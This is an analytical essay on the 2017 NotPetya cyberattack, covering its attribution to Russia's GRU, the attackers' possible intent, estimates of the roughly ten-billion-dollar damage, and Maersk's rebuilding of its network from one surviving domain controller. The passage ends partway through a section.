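Eleven days after the attack, Hackett (2017) wrote in Fortune's *Data Sheet* newsletter that security experts still disagreed about whether Russia, vigilante hackers or somebody else was responsible. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, and other evidence already pointed the same way. The operators had delivered NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software on the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, and paying the ransom could not restore a disk.

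The date is the weakest part of this evidence. The holiday was useful to an attacker because many people were away from work. Most employees of ISSP, a Kyiv security company that helped victims, had left for the holiday or were about to. But the attack also came a few days after a compromised M.E.Doc update. The operators had released different ransomware in May, also a few days after a compromised update, so they might have attacked on about 27 June even without the holiday.

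Earlier attacks on Ukraine provide stronger evidence. WIRED attributes them to Sandworm, a hacking group that American prosecutors later identified as Unit 74455 of the GRU. In 2015 and 2016, the group broke into dozens of Ukrainian companies and government bodies, including media outlets and railway firms, and destroyed terabytes of data. It also cut power in both winters, causing the first blackouts confirmed to be the work of hackers. NotPetya hit the electricity company Ukrenergo while it was still rebuilding its network with ISSP's help after the 2016 blackout.

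An attack in June 2017 intended to destroy Ukrainian data therefore continued an existing campaign. Another group could have been copying the earlier attackers, but ordinary criminals would have had little reason to spend months inside Ukrainian accounting software and then make it impossible for victims to recover their disks.

In February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed Russia. The White House called NotPetya "part of the Kremlin's ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine" (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and American intelligence agencies specifically named the Russian military. Meyer inferred that the two countries' intelligence services must have been fairly sure, because governments rarely make such accusations in public.

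The US Department of Justice went further in October 2020 by announcing charges against six officers of Unit 74455. It accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya, and the charges also covered the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The officers are unlikely to stand trial on these accusations because Russia does not extradite its citizens. But the indictment is more specific than the 2018 statements because it names individuals and describes what each of them allegedly did.

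Russia denies responsibility. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, rejected the 2018 accusations as "unsubstantiated and groundless". Russia also pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers, including those of the state oil company Rosneft, but those infections may only mean that the operators could not control where the worm spread.

### Three readings of the damage abroad

Russia denies releasing NotPetya, so it has never explained the attack's purpose. We have to infer it from what the makers built and how they used it. The evidence is strong that they wanted to destroy data in Ukraine, but it is less clear what they expected to happen in other countries.

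The damage abroad may have been an accident. WIRED calls the attack "likely more explosive than even its creators intended" and reports that many security experts regard the foreign victims as collateral damage. The infection of Rosneft is the best evidence for an accident, since the Russian military had no obvious reason to harm Russia's state oil company. NotPetya also spread quickly enough to take down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, ISSP told WIRED. The makers may not have tested it on a network as large as Maersk's and may have underestimated how far it would spread.

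It is harder to believe that they expected no foreign infections. They built NotPetya to take over company networks and to find distant parts of those networks through a server's address records. They must have known that multinational companies' networks cross borders. They could also have learned through M.E.Doc's backdoor which foreign companies used the program.

Bossert described something closer to indifference. He compared NotPetya to "using a nuclear bomb to achieve a small tactical victory" and called it reckless, as the White House had done. On this reading, the operators knew that NotPetya might escape from Ukraine and released it anyway. This explains the infection of Rosneft as easily as an accident does, without assuming that the makers didn't know how company networks work. The makers could still have been surprised by the scale of the damage, because people can underestimate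 a risk even when they are indifferent to it.

Craig Williams of Cisco Talos thinks the operators intended the damage abroad. He told WIRED that NotPetya was a political message to companies that doing business in Ukraine would have bad consequences. The foreign companies that lost systems often had offices in Ukraine, whereas a worm that searched the internet for targets, as WannaCry did, would have hit many companies with no connection to the country. This pattern fits Williams's view but is weak evidence for it, because an attack through M.E.Doc would have produced it even if the operators had been thinking only of Ukraine.

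The disguise counts against Williams's interpretation. People who send a warning usually want the recipients to know what it is about, but NotPetya looked like the work of criminals, and Russia denied involvement. Companies could still work out that their Ukrainian offices had exposed them, and a government might prefer a threat it can deny, but nothing apart from the damage itself suggests an intended message. The infection of Rosneft also fits badly with an operation to punish Russia's opponents.

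ISSP's staff suggested that, whichever of these aims the attackers had, they may also have wanted to destroy evidence of what they had done during their months inside Ukrainian networks. NotPetya's behaviour gives this some support, since CrowdStrike found that it deleted the Windows logs that record logins and other events, and erased its own file from the disk. But many attackers do this, and an attacker who only wanted to remove evidence would not have needed a program that spread to thousands of other machines.

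Indifference seems the most likely of the three readings. It explains why the makers concentrated on Ukraine and why they apparently did so little to protect anyone else, without assuming great ignorance or a message that nobody sent. The evidence cannot exclude the other two, because the three readings differ mainly in what the makers knew and wanted, and nobody has published their orders or discussions.

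### Did the makers try to limit the damage to Ukraine?

Halstead and Righetti say that NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, although it caused severe harm elsewhere. Their account comes closest to the view that the harm outside Ukraine was accidental, and it seems to conflict with the White House's description of the attack as indiscriminate.

Two features of the attack support the claim. The operators delivered NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. Conti and colleagues also note that NotPetya, unlike other ransomware, did not search the internet for victims. Its makers could probably have built it to do so, since WannaCry had done this with the same exploit. NotPetya would then have infected many more computers outside Ukraine, including in Russia.

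But the makers may have had other reasons for this choice. NotPetya spread most successfully by using stolen logins, which normally work only within one organisation. Searching the internet would also have made the attack easier to notice, perhaps before it had finished with the Ukrainian networks.

NotPetya also lacked an obvious safeguard, a check of the computer's country or language. CrowdStrike's two technical analyses mention no such check, though they describe several others, including checks of the Windows version, NotPetya's own privileges and the presence of certain antivirus programs. A copy that reached Maersk's headquarters in Denmark therefore behaved as it would have in Kyiv. The operators could also have used the identification numbers from M.E.Doc to leave out the Ukrainian offices of multinationals, but they evidently did not leave out Maersk's.

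NotPetya treated computers with Kaspersky's antivirus program differently, but it still encrypted their documents and prevented them from starting. Suiche found that it also overwrote the first ten sectors when it failed to replace the start-up code. He thought this was probably a response to security software that blocked such changes. NotPetya may have treated Kaspersky's program differently for the same reason, rather than to spare machines in Russia, where Kaspersky is based.

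Halstead and Righetti's claim is therefore reasonable if it means the makers chose a Ukrainian point of entry and a method of spreading that kept most infections in Ukraine, but too strong if it means the makers took care to protect other countries.

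## How much damage it did

Most of the machines NotPetya infected were in Ukraine, but multinationals based elsewhere probably bore most of the financial loss. The listed companies among them had to report their losses to shareholders, so we can check the usual estimate of ten billion dollars by adding up what the largest victims reported and then asking who else lost money.

### What the infected companies reported

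Merck gave the most detailed account. Its *2017 Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with US regulators, reports that Merck lost about 260 million dollars in sales in 2017 because it could not fill certain orders. Manufacturing problems and repairs cost it another 285 million, after about 45 million in insurance payments. Merck also lost a net 125 million in sales by borrowing doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, from a government stockpile. It expected a backlog of orders to cost it 200 million in sales in 2018. These four amounts add up to 870 million dollars, the figure WIRED gives for Merck.

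The true figure turned out lower. In its results for 2018, Merck (2019) put that year's lost sales at 150 million dollars instead of 200 million. The company also replaced the borrowed vaccine doses, which recovered the 125 million. That leaves 260 + 285 + 150 = 695 million dollars, or 740 million if we add back the insurers' payment, which only moved part of the loss to the insurers. Even this total mixes lost sales with costs, and lost sales overstate lost profit because a company that sells less of a drug saves some of the cost of making it.

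FedEx was vaguer about its losses. In July 2017 it told investors that TNT Express had lost revenue and was paying for repairs, but that it could not yet say how much. In September it reported that nearly all of TNT's critical systems had been restored, but that TNT's volume, revenue and profit were still below earlier levels. Two quarters later, it still mentioned a "lingering impact". The trade publication CIO Dive puts the cost at an estimated 400 million dollars. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a paper by three US Federal Reserve economists, gives the same figure in its list of losses at eight infected companies, which it compiled from regulatory filings and newspaper reports.

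The table uses Merck's own figures and, for the other companies, the amounts that journalists or the three economists collected.

| Company | Loss (million dollars) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 740 | Merck's annual report for 2017 and results for 2018, before insurance |
| FedEx (TNT Express) | 400 | Crosignani and colleagues; WIRED |
| Saint-Gobain | about 400 | WIRED |
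| Maersk | 250–300 | Maersk's chairman, speaking at Davos, in WIRED |
| Mondelez | 180–188 | Crosignani and colleagues; WIRED |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117–129 | Crosignani and colleagues; WIRED |
| Total | about 2,090–2,160 | |

The figure for Saint-Gobain, a French maker of building materials, is the least well supported. WIRED says only that the company lost "around the same amount" as FedEx, which could mean lost sales or lost profit. Maersk's figure may be too low, since most of the Maersk employees who spoke to WIRED suspected the accountants of understating it.

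Crosignani and colleagues also list smaller losses of 92 million dollars at the speech recognition software company Nuance, 43 million at the German skincare company Beiersdorf and 15 million at the advertising group WPP. These bring the total for nine companies to between 2.2 and 2.3 billion dollars, less than a quarter of the usual estimate.

The list leaves out all Ukrainian organisations, along with governments, hospitals and private companies that never published a figure. But if infected organisations alone lost ten billion dollars, those missing from the list must have lost nearly eight billion, more than three times the combined losses of the nine multinationals. That is hard to believe, because Ukraine's finance minister put the country's total loss at 0.5 per cent of its annual output, or about 560 million dollars, and a foreign company that lost several hundred million would have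 had trouble hiding it.

### What the insurance disputes add

Merck claimed far more from its insurers than it reported to shareholders. Its annual report had warned of possible disputes over coverage, and in the lawsuit that followed it claimed about 1.4 billion dollars, nearly twice the amount in the table. A company has reason to count losses broadly in an insurance claim and narrowly when it reports to investors. Merck told its investors that cyberattacks had so far had no material effect on its finances. With the larger figure, the losses of the six companies in the table rise to about 2.8 billion dollars, still far below ten billion.

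Some of Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and so did not apply to a cyberattack that reached an ordinary company through accounting software. Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez had sued its insurer, Zurich, in 2018 for more than 100 million dollars over a similar refusal. They settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms.

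The New Jersey courts interpreted the wording of an insurance policy. They didn't determine how much Merck had lost, and their decision would have been the same whether or not the GRU had released NotPetya. Insurers can also add an exclusion for state cyberattacks, so the next victim may not be able to rely on Merck's victory.

### Where the ten billion comes from

The figure became public in 2018, when Andy Greenberg reported in WIRED that a White House assessment had put the damage from NotPetya at more than ten billion dollars, and that Bossert had confirmed this. Bossert had left the administration by then, but he had been its most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, so he was in a position to know what was in the assessment.

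Halstead and Righetti looked for a public calculation behind the White House's assessment and found none, so we can't check whether it was right. We don't know which countries and companies the White House counted, whether it included losses at companies that NotPetya never infected, or how it valued days without work. American intelligence agencies may have known of losses that companies kept secret. But the White House was about to punish Russia for the attack, or had just done so, and had no reason to prefer a low number.

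Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in damage estimates for cyberattacks. Many come from news sites and company blogs that repeat one another. Witnesses and documents at a single congressional hearing in 2003 put the cost of one email worm, SoBig, anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion. The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya has a better source than most of these, but it also can't be checked by anyone outside the government.

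The two researchers found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method, the one by Crosignani and colleagues.

### What customers lost

An infected company can harm others that were never infected. When Maersk stopped taking bookings, a manufacturer that relied on it might have run out of parts, even though its own computers were working. This would be a spillover loss, meaning a loss borne by uninfected customers or suppliers of an infected firm.

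According to WIRED, the gate at Maersk's terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, stopped working on the morning of the attack, and hundreds of trucks queued for miles until the police told the drivers to leave. About 3,000 trucks visit the terminal on a good day. Sixteen other Maersk terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai, had the same problem. Customers could pay for last-minute space on other ships or for air freight, or find somewhere to store their goods. Some containers held food that needed refrigeration. One freight forwarder, who arranges shipments for cargo owners, couldn't locate some of his containers for three months.

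Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure such losses worldwide. They found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected firms in a commercial database of nearly a million relationships between companies. They then compared these companies' accounts with those of similar companies that had no such connection, using data on 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment of about the same size. One ships with Maersk, which NotPetya infected, and the other with Evergreen Marine, which it did not. If the two companies' profits moved together before June 2017 and the Maersk customer's profits then fell behind, the attack is a plausible cause. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, because it compares the change at one group of firms with the change at another. In simplified form, the equation is

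profit ÷ assets = firm's usual level + peer group's level that year + β × (affected customer, 2017 or later) + error

Profit here means profit before interest and tax. A peer group consists of firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The term in brackets is 1 for an affected customer in 2017 or 2018 and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far the affected customers fell behind their peers.

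The estimate of β was −0.013, meaning that the customers' profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets, about a quarter of what the median firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at 7.3 billion dollars, which they call conservative. That is four times the 1.8 billion that the eight infected firms reported, and the version that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2023 gives the same ratio.

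The study's other results fit the idea that the attack caused the loss. Customers suffered most if they had few alternative suppliers or bought specialised goods. The effect on suppliers was too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because they could still deliver or could sell to somebody else. The customers' own customers showed no effect, so the harm seems to have spread only to direct customers. Many affected firms used their cash reserves and borrowed from banks, so they did not have to cut investment or jobs.

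### How precise is the 7.3 billion?

The total is much less certain than it looks. The standard error of β was 0.006, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.013 ± 1.96 × 0.006, or a fall in profits of between 0.1 and 2.5 per cent of assets. If the dollar amount changes in proportion, the customers lost between 0.7 and 14 billion dollars. We can be fairly confident that the customers lost money, but not that they lost four times as much as the infected firms.

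Converting the percentage into dollars adds more uncertainty. The affected customers in the sample had average assets of about 42 billion dollars, because a few of them were enormous. A loss of 1.3 per cent of that is about 550 million, or nearly 130 billion dollars a year for 233 customers, which is implausible for an attack that cost the infected firms themselves about two billion. The comparison gives each company the same weight, so smaller customers with large proportional losses may account for much of the result. The estimate of 7.3 billion, a cautious choice from a very wide range, works out at 31 million dollars per customer, or 1.3 per cent of the assets of a company with about 2.4 billion in assets.

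The timing is also imprecise, because the data are annual and the study counts all of 2017 and 2018 as the period after the attack. Anything else that hurt the customers of Maersk, FedEx or Merck in those two years could have affected the result. To reduce this problem, Crosignani and colleagues repeated the comparison using only peers with suppliers in the same industries as the infected firms, and the estimate hardly changed.

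The spillover estimate leaves out some losses. The database mainly covers large listed companies, so it would not include a small trucking firm that waited outside the terminal in Elizabeth. The head of a local truckers' association told WIRED that truckers and trucking companies there lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed. The estimate also excludes the customers of Saint-Gobain, because the database had no information on its supply chain from before the attack, and it excludes the customers of every infected firm in Ukraine and Russia.

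### When one firm's loss is another's gain

Losses at individual companies can also exaggerate the loss to society. Suppose a shipping company loses 100 million dollars of bookings because its computers are down, and its competitors take over 70 million dollars of those bookings. The company correctly reports 100 million dollars in lost sales, but society loses much less because most of the cargo still reaches its destination. Society loses the shipping that did not happen, plus the extra cost and delay of moving the rest at short notice.

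The same problem affects the study of customers, where it can cause a loss to be counted twice. For example, a maker of medical equipment might earn 10 million dollars less because its parts are stuck in a port, while a rival earns 10 million more because a hospital buys from it instead. Together the two companies would have lost nothing, but if the rival were the only firm in the comparison group, the affected company would appear to have fallen behind by 20 million. If the group instead consisted of ten rivals that each gained one million, the difference would be 11 million. Halstead and Righetti point out that the study does not estimate how much competitors gained, and they think it would be hard to find out.

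Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf reported that the attack had shifted 35 million euros of sales from the second quarter of 2017 to the third, and Merck recorded sales in 2018 when it replaced the vaccines it had borrowed. An estimate that stops at the end of the quarter or the year will count such sales as losses.

Competitors' gains don't offset the cost of repairs. Mondelez spent 84 million dollars investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and Nuance spent 24 million on restoration. The companies that sold them computers and expert help gained revenue, but they had to use labour and equipment that could have gone to something else.

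### Is ten billion about right?

Halstead and Righetti add the 1.8 billion dollars that infected firms reported to the 7.3 billion that their customers lost. The total, 9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, is close to the White House figure. But it combines different kinds of loss, because the infected firms' figure consists of lost sales and expenses, while the customers' figure is lost profit. The agreement with the White House may also be a coincidence, since the government may have counted only infected organisations, in which case the two figures measure different damage.

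The 9.1 billion dollar figure excludes losses in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti adjust for this and get a worldwide total of roughly 17 billion dollars. The 9.1 billion is about 12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, so the adjustment adds at least 4.6 billion, or about 3.4 billion at 2017 prices. That would be around 3 per cent of Ukraine's annual output, six times what the finance minister claimed.

They also made an estimate based on the minister's claim. If Ukraine lost 560 million dollars and had 500,000 infections, each infection cost about 1,100 dollars. They assumed that the cost of an infection rose in proportion to a country's income per person, so an infection in Germany cost 17 times as much as one in Ukraine. This gave a worldwide total of about 2.6 billion dollars. They trust this method less, partly because the head of Ukraine's cyber police had dismissed such figures as "rather arbitrary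 calculations" in the same news report that quoted the minister.

The 2.6 billion dollar figure also seems too low because it leaves about 2 billion for all countries outside Ukraine, and nine companies alone reported more than that. The cost per infection in Ukraine, 1,100 dollars, is suspiciously small too. It would cover a new office computer but leave little for weeks of lost work.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at 3 to 10 billion dollars and prefer the upper end. That is reasonable for the combined losses of everyone who lost money, although the spillover study is so imprecise that the true figure could exceed 10 billion. The net loss to the world economy was smaller, because competitors gained some of what the victims lost. About 2 billion of the total comes from company reports, and most of the rest depends on one statistical estimate. "On the order of ten billion" is a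 fair summary if it is read as a rough estimate.

### Harm to people and public services

WIRED reports that in Ukraine NotPetya hit more than 22 banks, six power companies, two airports, at least four hospitals in Kyiv and nearly every agency of the national government. "The government was dead," said Volodymyr Omelyan, the infrastructure minister. At Oschadbank, the country's second-largest bank, about 90 percent of several thousand computers stopped working. The attack also disabled computers used by scientists at the Chernobyl site.

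Cash machines and card terminals also failed, so people couldn't always spend the money they had in the bank. Oleh Derevianko, the founder of the security company ISSP, stopped for petrol on the way to his family's village, but the station could not take his card. He had no cash and wondered whether he had enough fuel to get there. Others worried about buying groceries, collecting prescriptions or receiving their wages and pensions. Damage estimates based on company accounts leave out most of this disruption.

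The attack also affected hospitals that had no infected computers. Nuance ran an online service that turned doctors' dictation into written records, and hospitals that relied on it lost the service when NotPetya infected the company. The financial estimate includes Nuance's 68 million dollars in lost revenue, but not the effect on doctors, who had to find another way to write up their notes, or any mistakes that resulted.

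The attack temporarily stopped production at Merck. Demand for Gardasil 9 was also higher than expected, so the company could not make enough and borrowed doses from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's stockpile of children's vaccines. Merck reported that the borrowing reduced its sales in the third quarter of 2017 by about 240 million dollars. It replaced some of the doses before the end of the year and the rest in 2018. The stockpile covered the shortage as intended, but for about a year it held fewer doses than it should have, which left the country less protected against another interruption in supply. Merck also failed to fill orders for other products in some markets. Its accounts give the value of those orders but contain no information about the patients who were waiting for them.

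Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a death to NotPetya, and Bossert told WIRED that there had been "no loss of life". The lack of reported deaths makes it very unlikely that the attack killed many people, since doctors and relatives would have noticed, but it is weaker evidence that nobody died. If a hospital in Kyiv treated a patient late because its computers were down, and the patient died, the death certificate would give the illness as the cause. To find such deaths, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes in affected and unaffected hospitals.

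### As a share of output

World output in 2017 was about 81 trillion dollars. If NotPetya cost ten billion, its share was

10 billion ÷ 81,000 billion = 0.00012, or about 0.012 per cent.

NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage equaled about 65 minutes of world economic output in 2017. Even a loss of $20 billion would have equaled less than two and a half hours of output. These comparisons only give a sense of scale, because lost sales and repair bills are not the same as lost output.

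Ukraine's output in 2017 was about 112 billion dollars. With the finance minister's estimate, its share was

0.56 billion ÷ 112 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

This equals nearly two days of the country's production and is about 40 times the share the world lost. If the higher total of 17 billion dollars is right, Ukraine lost about 3 per cent of its annual production, or eleven days' worth. A loss of that size would show in a country's annual growth figures, though many countries have recovered from worse recessions.

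Dollar figures also understate the harm in Ukraine relative to other countries. Halstead and Righetti note that income per person was 10 to 20 times higher in other affected countries. Economists often assume that the harm from losing a dollar is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, Ukraine's loss of $560 million did as much harm as a loss of $5.6 to $11.2 billion would have done in those richer countries. The calculation is rough because some of the loss fell on companies and their owners, who are not typical citizens. But it suggests that Ukrainians may have suffered as much as everyone else combined, even if foreign companies lost most of the money.

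### Bounded for whom?

The damage was bounded even at the worst-hit multinationals, none of which collapsed. Maersk lost about 0.4 per cent of the value of its assets, FedEx 1.2 per cent and Nuance, the most heavily affected of the eight companies, 1.6 per cent, according to figures from Crosignani and colleagues. Maersk's chairman said its shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent during the outage because employees did so much of the work by hand. The company rebuilt its network within weeks. Merck's sales grew by 5 per cent the following year.

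Ukraine's government and banks also resumed work, and the country's economy did not collapse. But some losses can be ruinous without showing up in a national average. A multinational can spread its losses over many countries and years, and it may have insurance. Maersk paid one customer about a million dollars for a chartered jet after what he described as a two-minute conversation, while the truckers at its New Jersey terminal got nothing for the days they lost. A Ukrainian firm that lost the only copy of its accounts would have been even worse off, but its loss would be too small to affect the totals above.

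## How Maersk rebuilt its network from one surviving server

Maersk rebuilt its network within weeks from one surviving copy of its directory, the database of accounts and permissions that its Windows computers relied on. NotPetya had destroyed every other copy that the recovery team could find. The surviving copy was on a server in West Africa that a power cut had disconnected. The best-known account of the recovery, Andy Greenberg's in WIRED, relies mostly on unnamed employees. Maersk's chairman, its technology chief and others, speaking on the record, confirm the outline but disagree about many details, including which country the server was in.

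### The first hours

The attack was not obvious at first. *Ransomware* (Palmer, 2019) quotes Lewis Woodcock, Maersk's head of cybersecurity compliance, who remembered laptops "sporadically restarting" and then offices full of black screens. Within half an hour, people at the Copenhagen headquarters were running down corridors telling colleagues to unplug their computers. Some had to jump over security gates because the key-card system had stopped working.

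Adam Banks, the technology chief, decided to shut down the whole network. WIRED says this took more than two hours, while Banks remembers six to eight. Even two hours was too slow to save much, because NotPetya had spread through the company in about seven minutes. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. The desk phones had stopped too, so Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. He also sent analysts to a nearby café to find out whether somebody was attacking Maersk in particular.

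Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports these details from a talk Banks gave eight years later, and he seems to have misremembered some of them. He said that everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 am, but the attackers only began diverting M.E.Doc's customers to their own server at about 11:12 Copenhagen time. WIRED reports that an executive sent the IT staff home at around 3 pm, which is more plausible. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, was in California and got a phone call at 4 am, which was 1 pm in Copenhagen.

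### Ports without cargo lists

The attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, including one in New Jersey where trucks queued. A container ship sends the terminal an electronic list of what is on board and where it is stowed. NotPetya had wiped the software that received these lists, so terminal staff could not tell which containers to unload or what was in them.

WIRED says the ships' computers escaped infection, but Idaho National Laboratory, working from public reports, states that NotPetya reached ship computers used to communicate with ports. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* notes that Maersk kept control of its vessels, so the disagreement seems to be about the computers that exchanged paperwork with the ports rather than those that steered the ships.

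Employees taped paper documents to containers and took orders through personal Gmail accounts, spreadsheets and WhatsApp. One customer booked 500 containers over WhatsApp. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that the company gave priority to refrigerated cargo.

In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Banks says that 95 per cent of containers arrived on time. This is compatible with the 20 per cent fall in volume, because Maersk could carry less cargo than usual and still deliver most of it on time. Banks says this depended on port authorities, who for four weeks let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the documents afterwards. He thinks they agreed because Maersk had been open about what had happened.

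### Why copying between servers was not a backup

Maersk ran its recovery from an office in Maidenhead, west of London, with help from the consultancy Deloitte. Staff there soon found backups of almost all the company's servers, made between three and seven days before the attack. They found none for the roughly 150 domain controllers, which held the company's Microsoft Active Directory.

Maersk's other backups were of little use without a domain controller. A restored booking server would have contained last week's bookings, but employees could not have logged in to use them. Many programs also log in to one another through accounts in the directory, so restoring a program did not necessarily make it work. Banks adds that NotPetya had infected the server that held the index of backups.

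Maersk had no separate backup of the directory because the controllers constantly copied changes to one another. This arrangement works well when machines fail separately. If a fire destroys the controller in one office, the company can set up a new one and copy the directory from any of the others. If each of the 150 controllers had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, independently of the rest, the chance of all of them failing in the same week would be 0.01^150, or 10^−300.

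NotPetya made the controllers' failures depend on one another. Once it had an administrator's login that worked on every controller, it could destroy them all, so the chance of losing everything was roughly the chance of a worm getting such a login. A 151st controller on the same network would hardly have helped. Constant copying between controllers also offers little protection against mistakes, because if somebody accidentally deletes a thousand accounts, the controllers copy the deletion too.

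A backup therefore has to preserve an earlier state of the data in a place that an attacker on the network can't reach. Companies had spent years replacing tapes with backups that stayed connected, which are faster and more convenient. Banks now thinks a company must assume that an attack will hit anything attached to its network. He suggests connecting backup systems in a weekly rotation, so that some are always offline, although a company may then lose up to a week of changes.

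Powell says that NotPetya's makers designed it specifically to destroy online backups. CrowdStrike's analysis supports the weaker claim that backup files were among the 65 file types NotPetya encrypted. Online backup systems running Windows were also in danger simply because they were on the network.

Maersk's continuity plans made no provision for losing all its technology at once, Banks told Computer Weekly. Its crisis plans dealt with physical assets such as ships and ports, and a crisis at one port doesn't stop work at the others.

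### The disk from West Africa

The Maidenhead team called hundreds of administrators around the world to ask whether any domain controller had survived. According to WIRED, they found one in Ghana, which a power cut had left offline when NotPetya spread through the network.

The surviving server held several hundred gigabytes of data, and the Ghana office's internet connection was slow. At ten megabits per second, for example, 300 gigabytes would take nearly three days to send. The team decided to fly somebody to London with the disk instead, but nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. One employee therefore flew to Nigeria and handed the disk at the airport to a colleague, who took it on a six-and-a-half-hour flight to Heathrow.

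Maersk's executives tell a different version. In 2025 Banks said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power had been out for 48 hours. He said the company jet collected the disk and the local administrator who had removed it. Powell also places the server in Lagos but says it went to Copenhagen. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, which reports one of his talks, Maersk booked it a first-class seat on the next flight.

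The versions agree that a power cut saved a single copy and that somebody carried it to Europe by air. Two members of Maersk's identity and access team, Gavin Ashton and Bharat Halai, support the most important part, that only one copy survived. On the podcast The Ransomware Files, they describe rescuing the "sole surviving copy of Active Directory". The copy's original location is harder to establish. WIRED published its account about a year after the attack and drew on people who had worked in Maidenhead. Powell had not yet joined Maersk at the time of the attack, but Banks was in charge of its technology. One possible explanation for the disagreement, though only a guess, is that the disk changed hands in Nigeria and executives who heard about the handover later remembered Nigeria as the place where it came from.

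The team restored the first controller on a Surface Pro 4 tablet, according to Quest's *Why Active Directory phased recovery is the difference between hours and weeks*, which cites Ashton. Because the tablet could not serve the whole company, technicians used its working directory to set up further controllers. They relied on the same copying between controllers that had earlier failed to protect the directory.

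According to Banks's timetable in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Maersk retrieved the copy in the first three days and rebuilt the directory between days four and nine. Powell thinks nine days was much too slow and that companies should aim for 24 hours, because so many other repairs have to wait for the directory.

### Rebuilding the servers and computers

Maersk chose to wipe and reinstall its machines rather than clean them. Banks says that Microsoft broke NotPetya's encryption, but only one device at a time, which was impractical for tens of thousands of computers. He estimates that reinstalling saved eight to ten days. Wiping the machines also erased whatever employees had stored only on them.

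The Maidenhead team could not use Maersk's old equipment in case it infected the new systems, so staff bought laptops and mobile Wi-Fi devices from local shops. They prepared a new version of the company's Windows installation and planned to send it out on USB sticks. No shop had enough sticks, so Banks arranged for Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the installation over their own networks to offices near Maersk's, where people copied it to sticks. Sales and support staff learned to install it so that the technicians could do other work. In Copenhagen, help desk staff lined up computers on canteen tables, 20 at a time.

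Maersk and other victims also needed outside experts. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* reports that consultancies and technology firms could not supply some of the skills Maersk needed, so it borrowed specialists from customers, suppliers and partners that NotPetya had not hit.

The figures for the damage differ from one speaker to another.

| Source of the figures | Computers | Servers | Applications |
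|---|---|---|---|
| Snabe, January 2018 | 45,000 reinstalled | 4,000 reinstalled | 2,500 reinstalled |
| Banks, 2019 | 49,000 laptops destroyed | about 3,500 of 6,200 destroyed | about 1,000 of 1,200 destroyed |
| Powell, June 2019 | more than 40,000 disabled | 3,000 disabled | more than 1,000 unrecoverable |
| Deloitte | more than 60,000 laptops built | no total given | no total given |

Some of the differences may arise because the sources counted different things. Deloitte's total, for instance, could include uninfected laptops that Maersk replaced or upgraded to Windows 10. The figures for computers and servers are close enough to establish the scale, but the number of applications is much less certain.

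Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, reported that Maersk began taking online bookings again on Friday 30 June, three days after the attack. By Sunday all its terminals had resumed work, and on Monday it reopened its key applications. But according to WIRED, the terminals took more than a week to return to anything like normal. Banks says Maersk took two weeks to restore all its global applications and four weeks to restore all its laptops.

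ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports Snabe's claim at Davos that Maersk had reinstalled everything in ten days. That cannot be true of the computers, because Banks counted only 2,000 new laptops by the ninth day, and Maersk did not start giving computers back to most of its staff until about two weeks after the attack. Restoring the directory and other essential systems did take about ten days. Deloitte, which had its own reasons to present the work as a success, says that rebuilding the core of Maersk's IT took five weeks.

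The cost estimates grew over time. In its report for the second quarter of 2017, Maersk expected a loss of 200 to 300 million dollars, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*, and Snabe, the chairman, narrowed this to 250 to 300 million. Banks said 350 million in 2019. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the same total to him, with 30 million of it for recovery. In 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at 700 million, excluding lost revenue, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier figure. The range of 250 to 300 million is the safest estimate, since Snabe gave it within seven months of the attack and it fits what Maersk had told investors.

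### What if no controller had survived?

Powell has said that Maersk could recover only because of the surviving copy. He says in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed after falling …* that the attack was at one point "an extinction-level event". But Banks, who was there, estimated only that the disk saved up to four weeks.

The recovery team knew of no other intact copy and used this one. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but Maersk had at least two alternatives.

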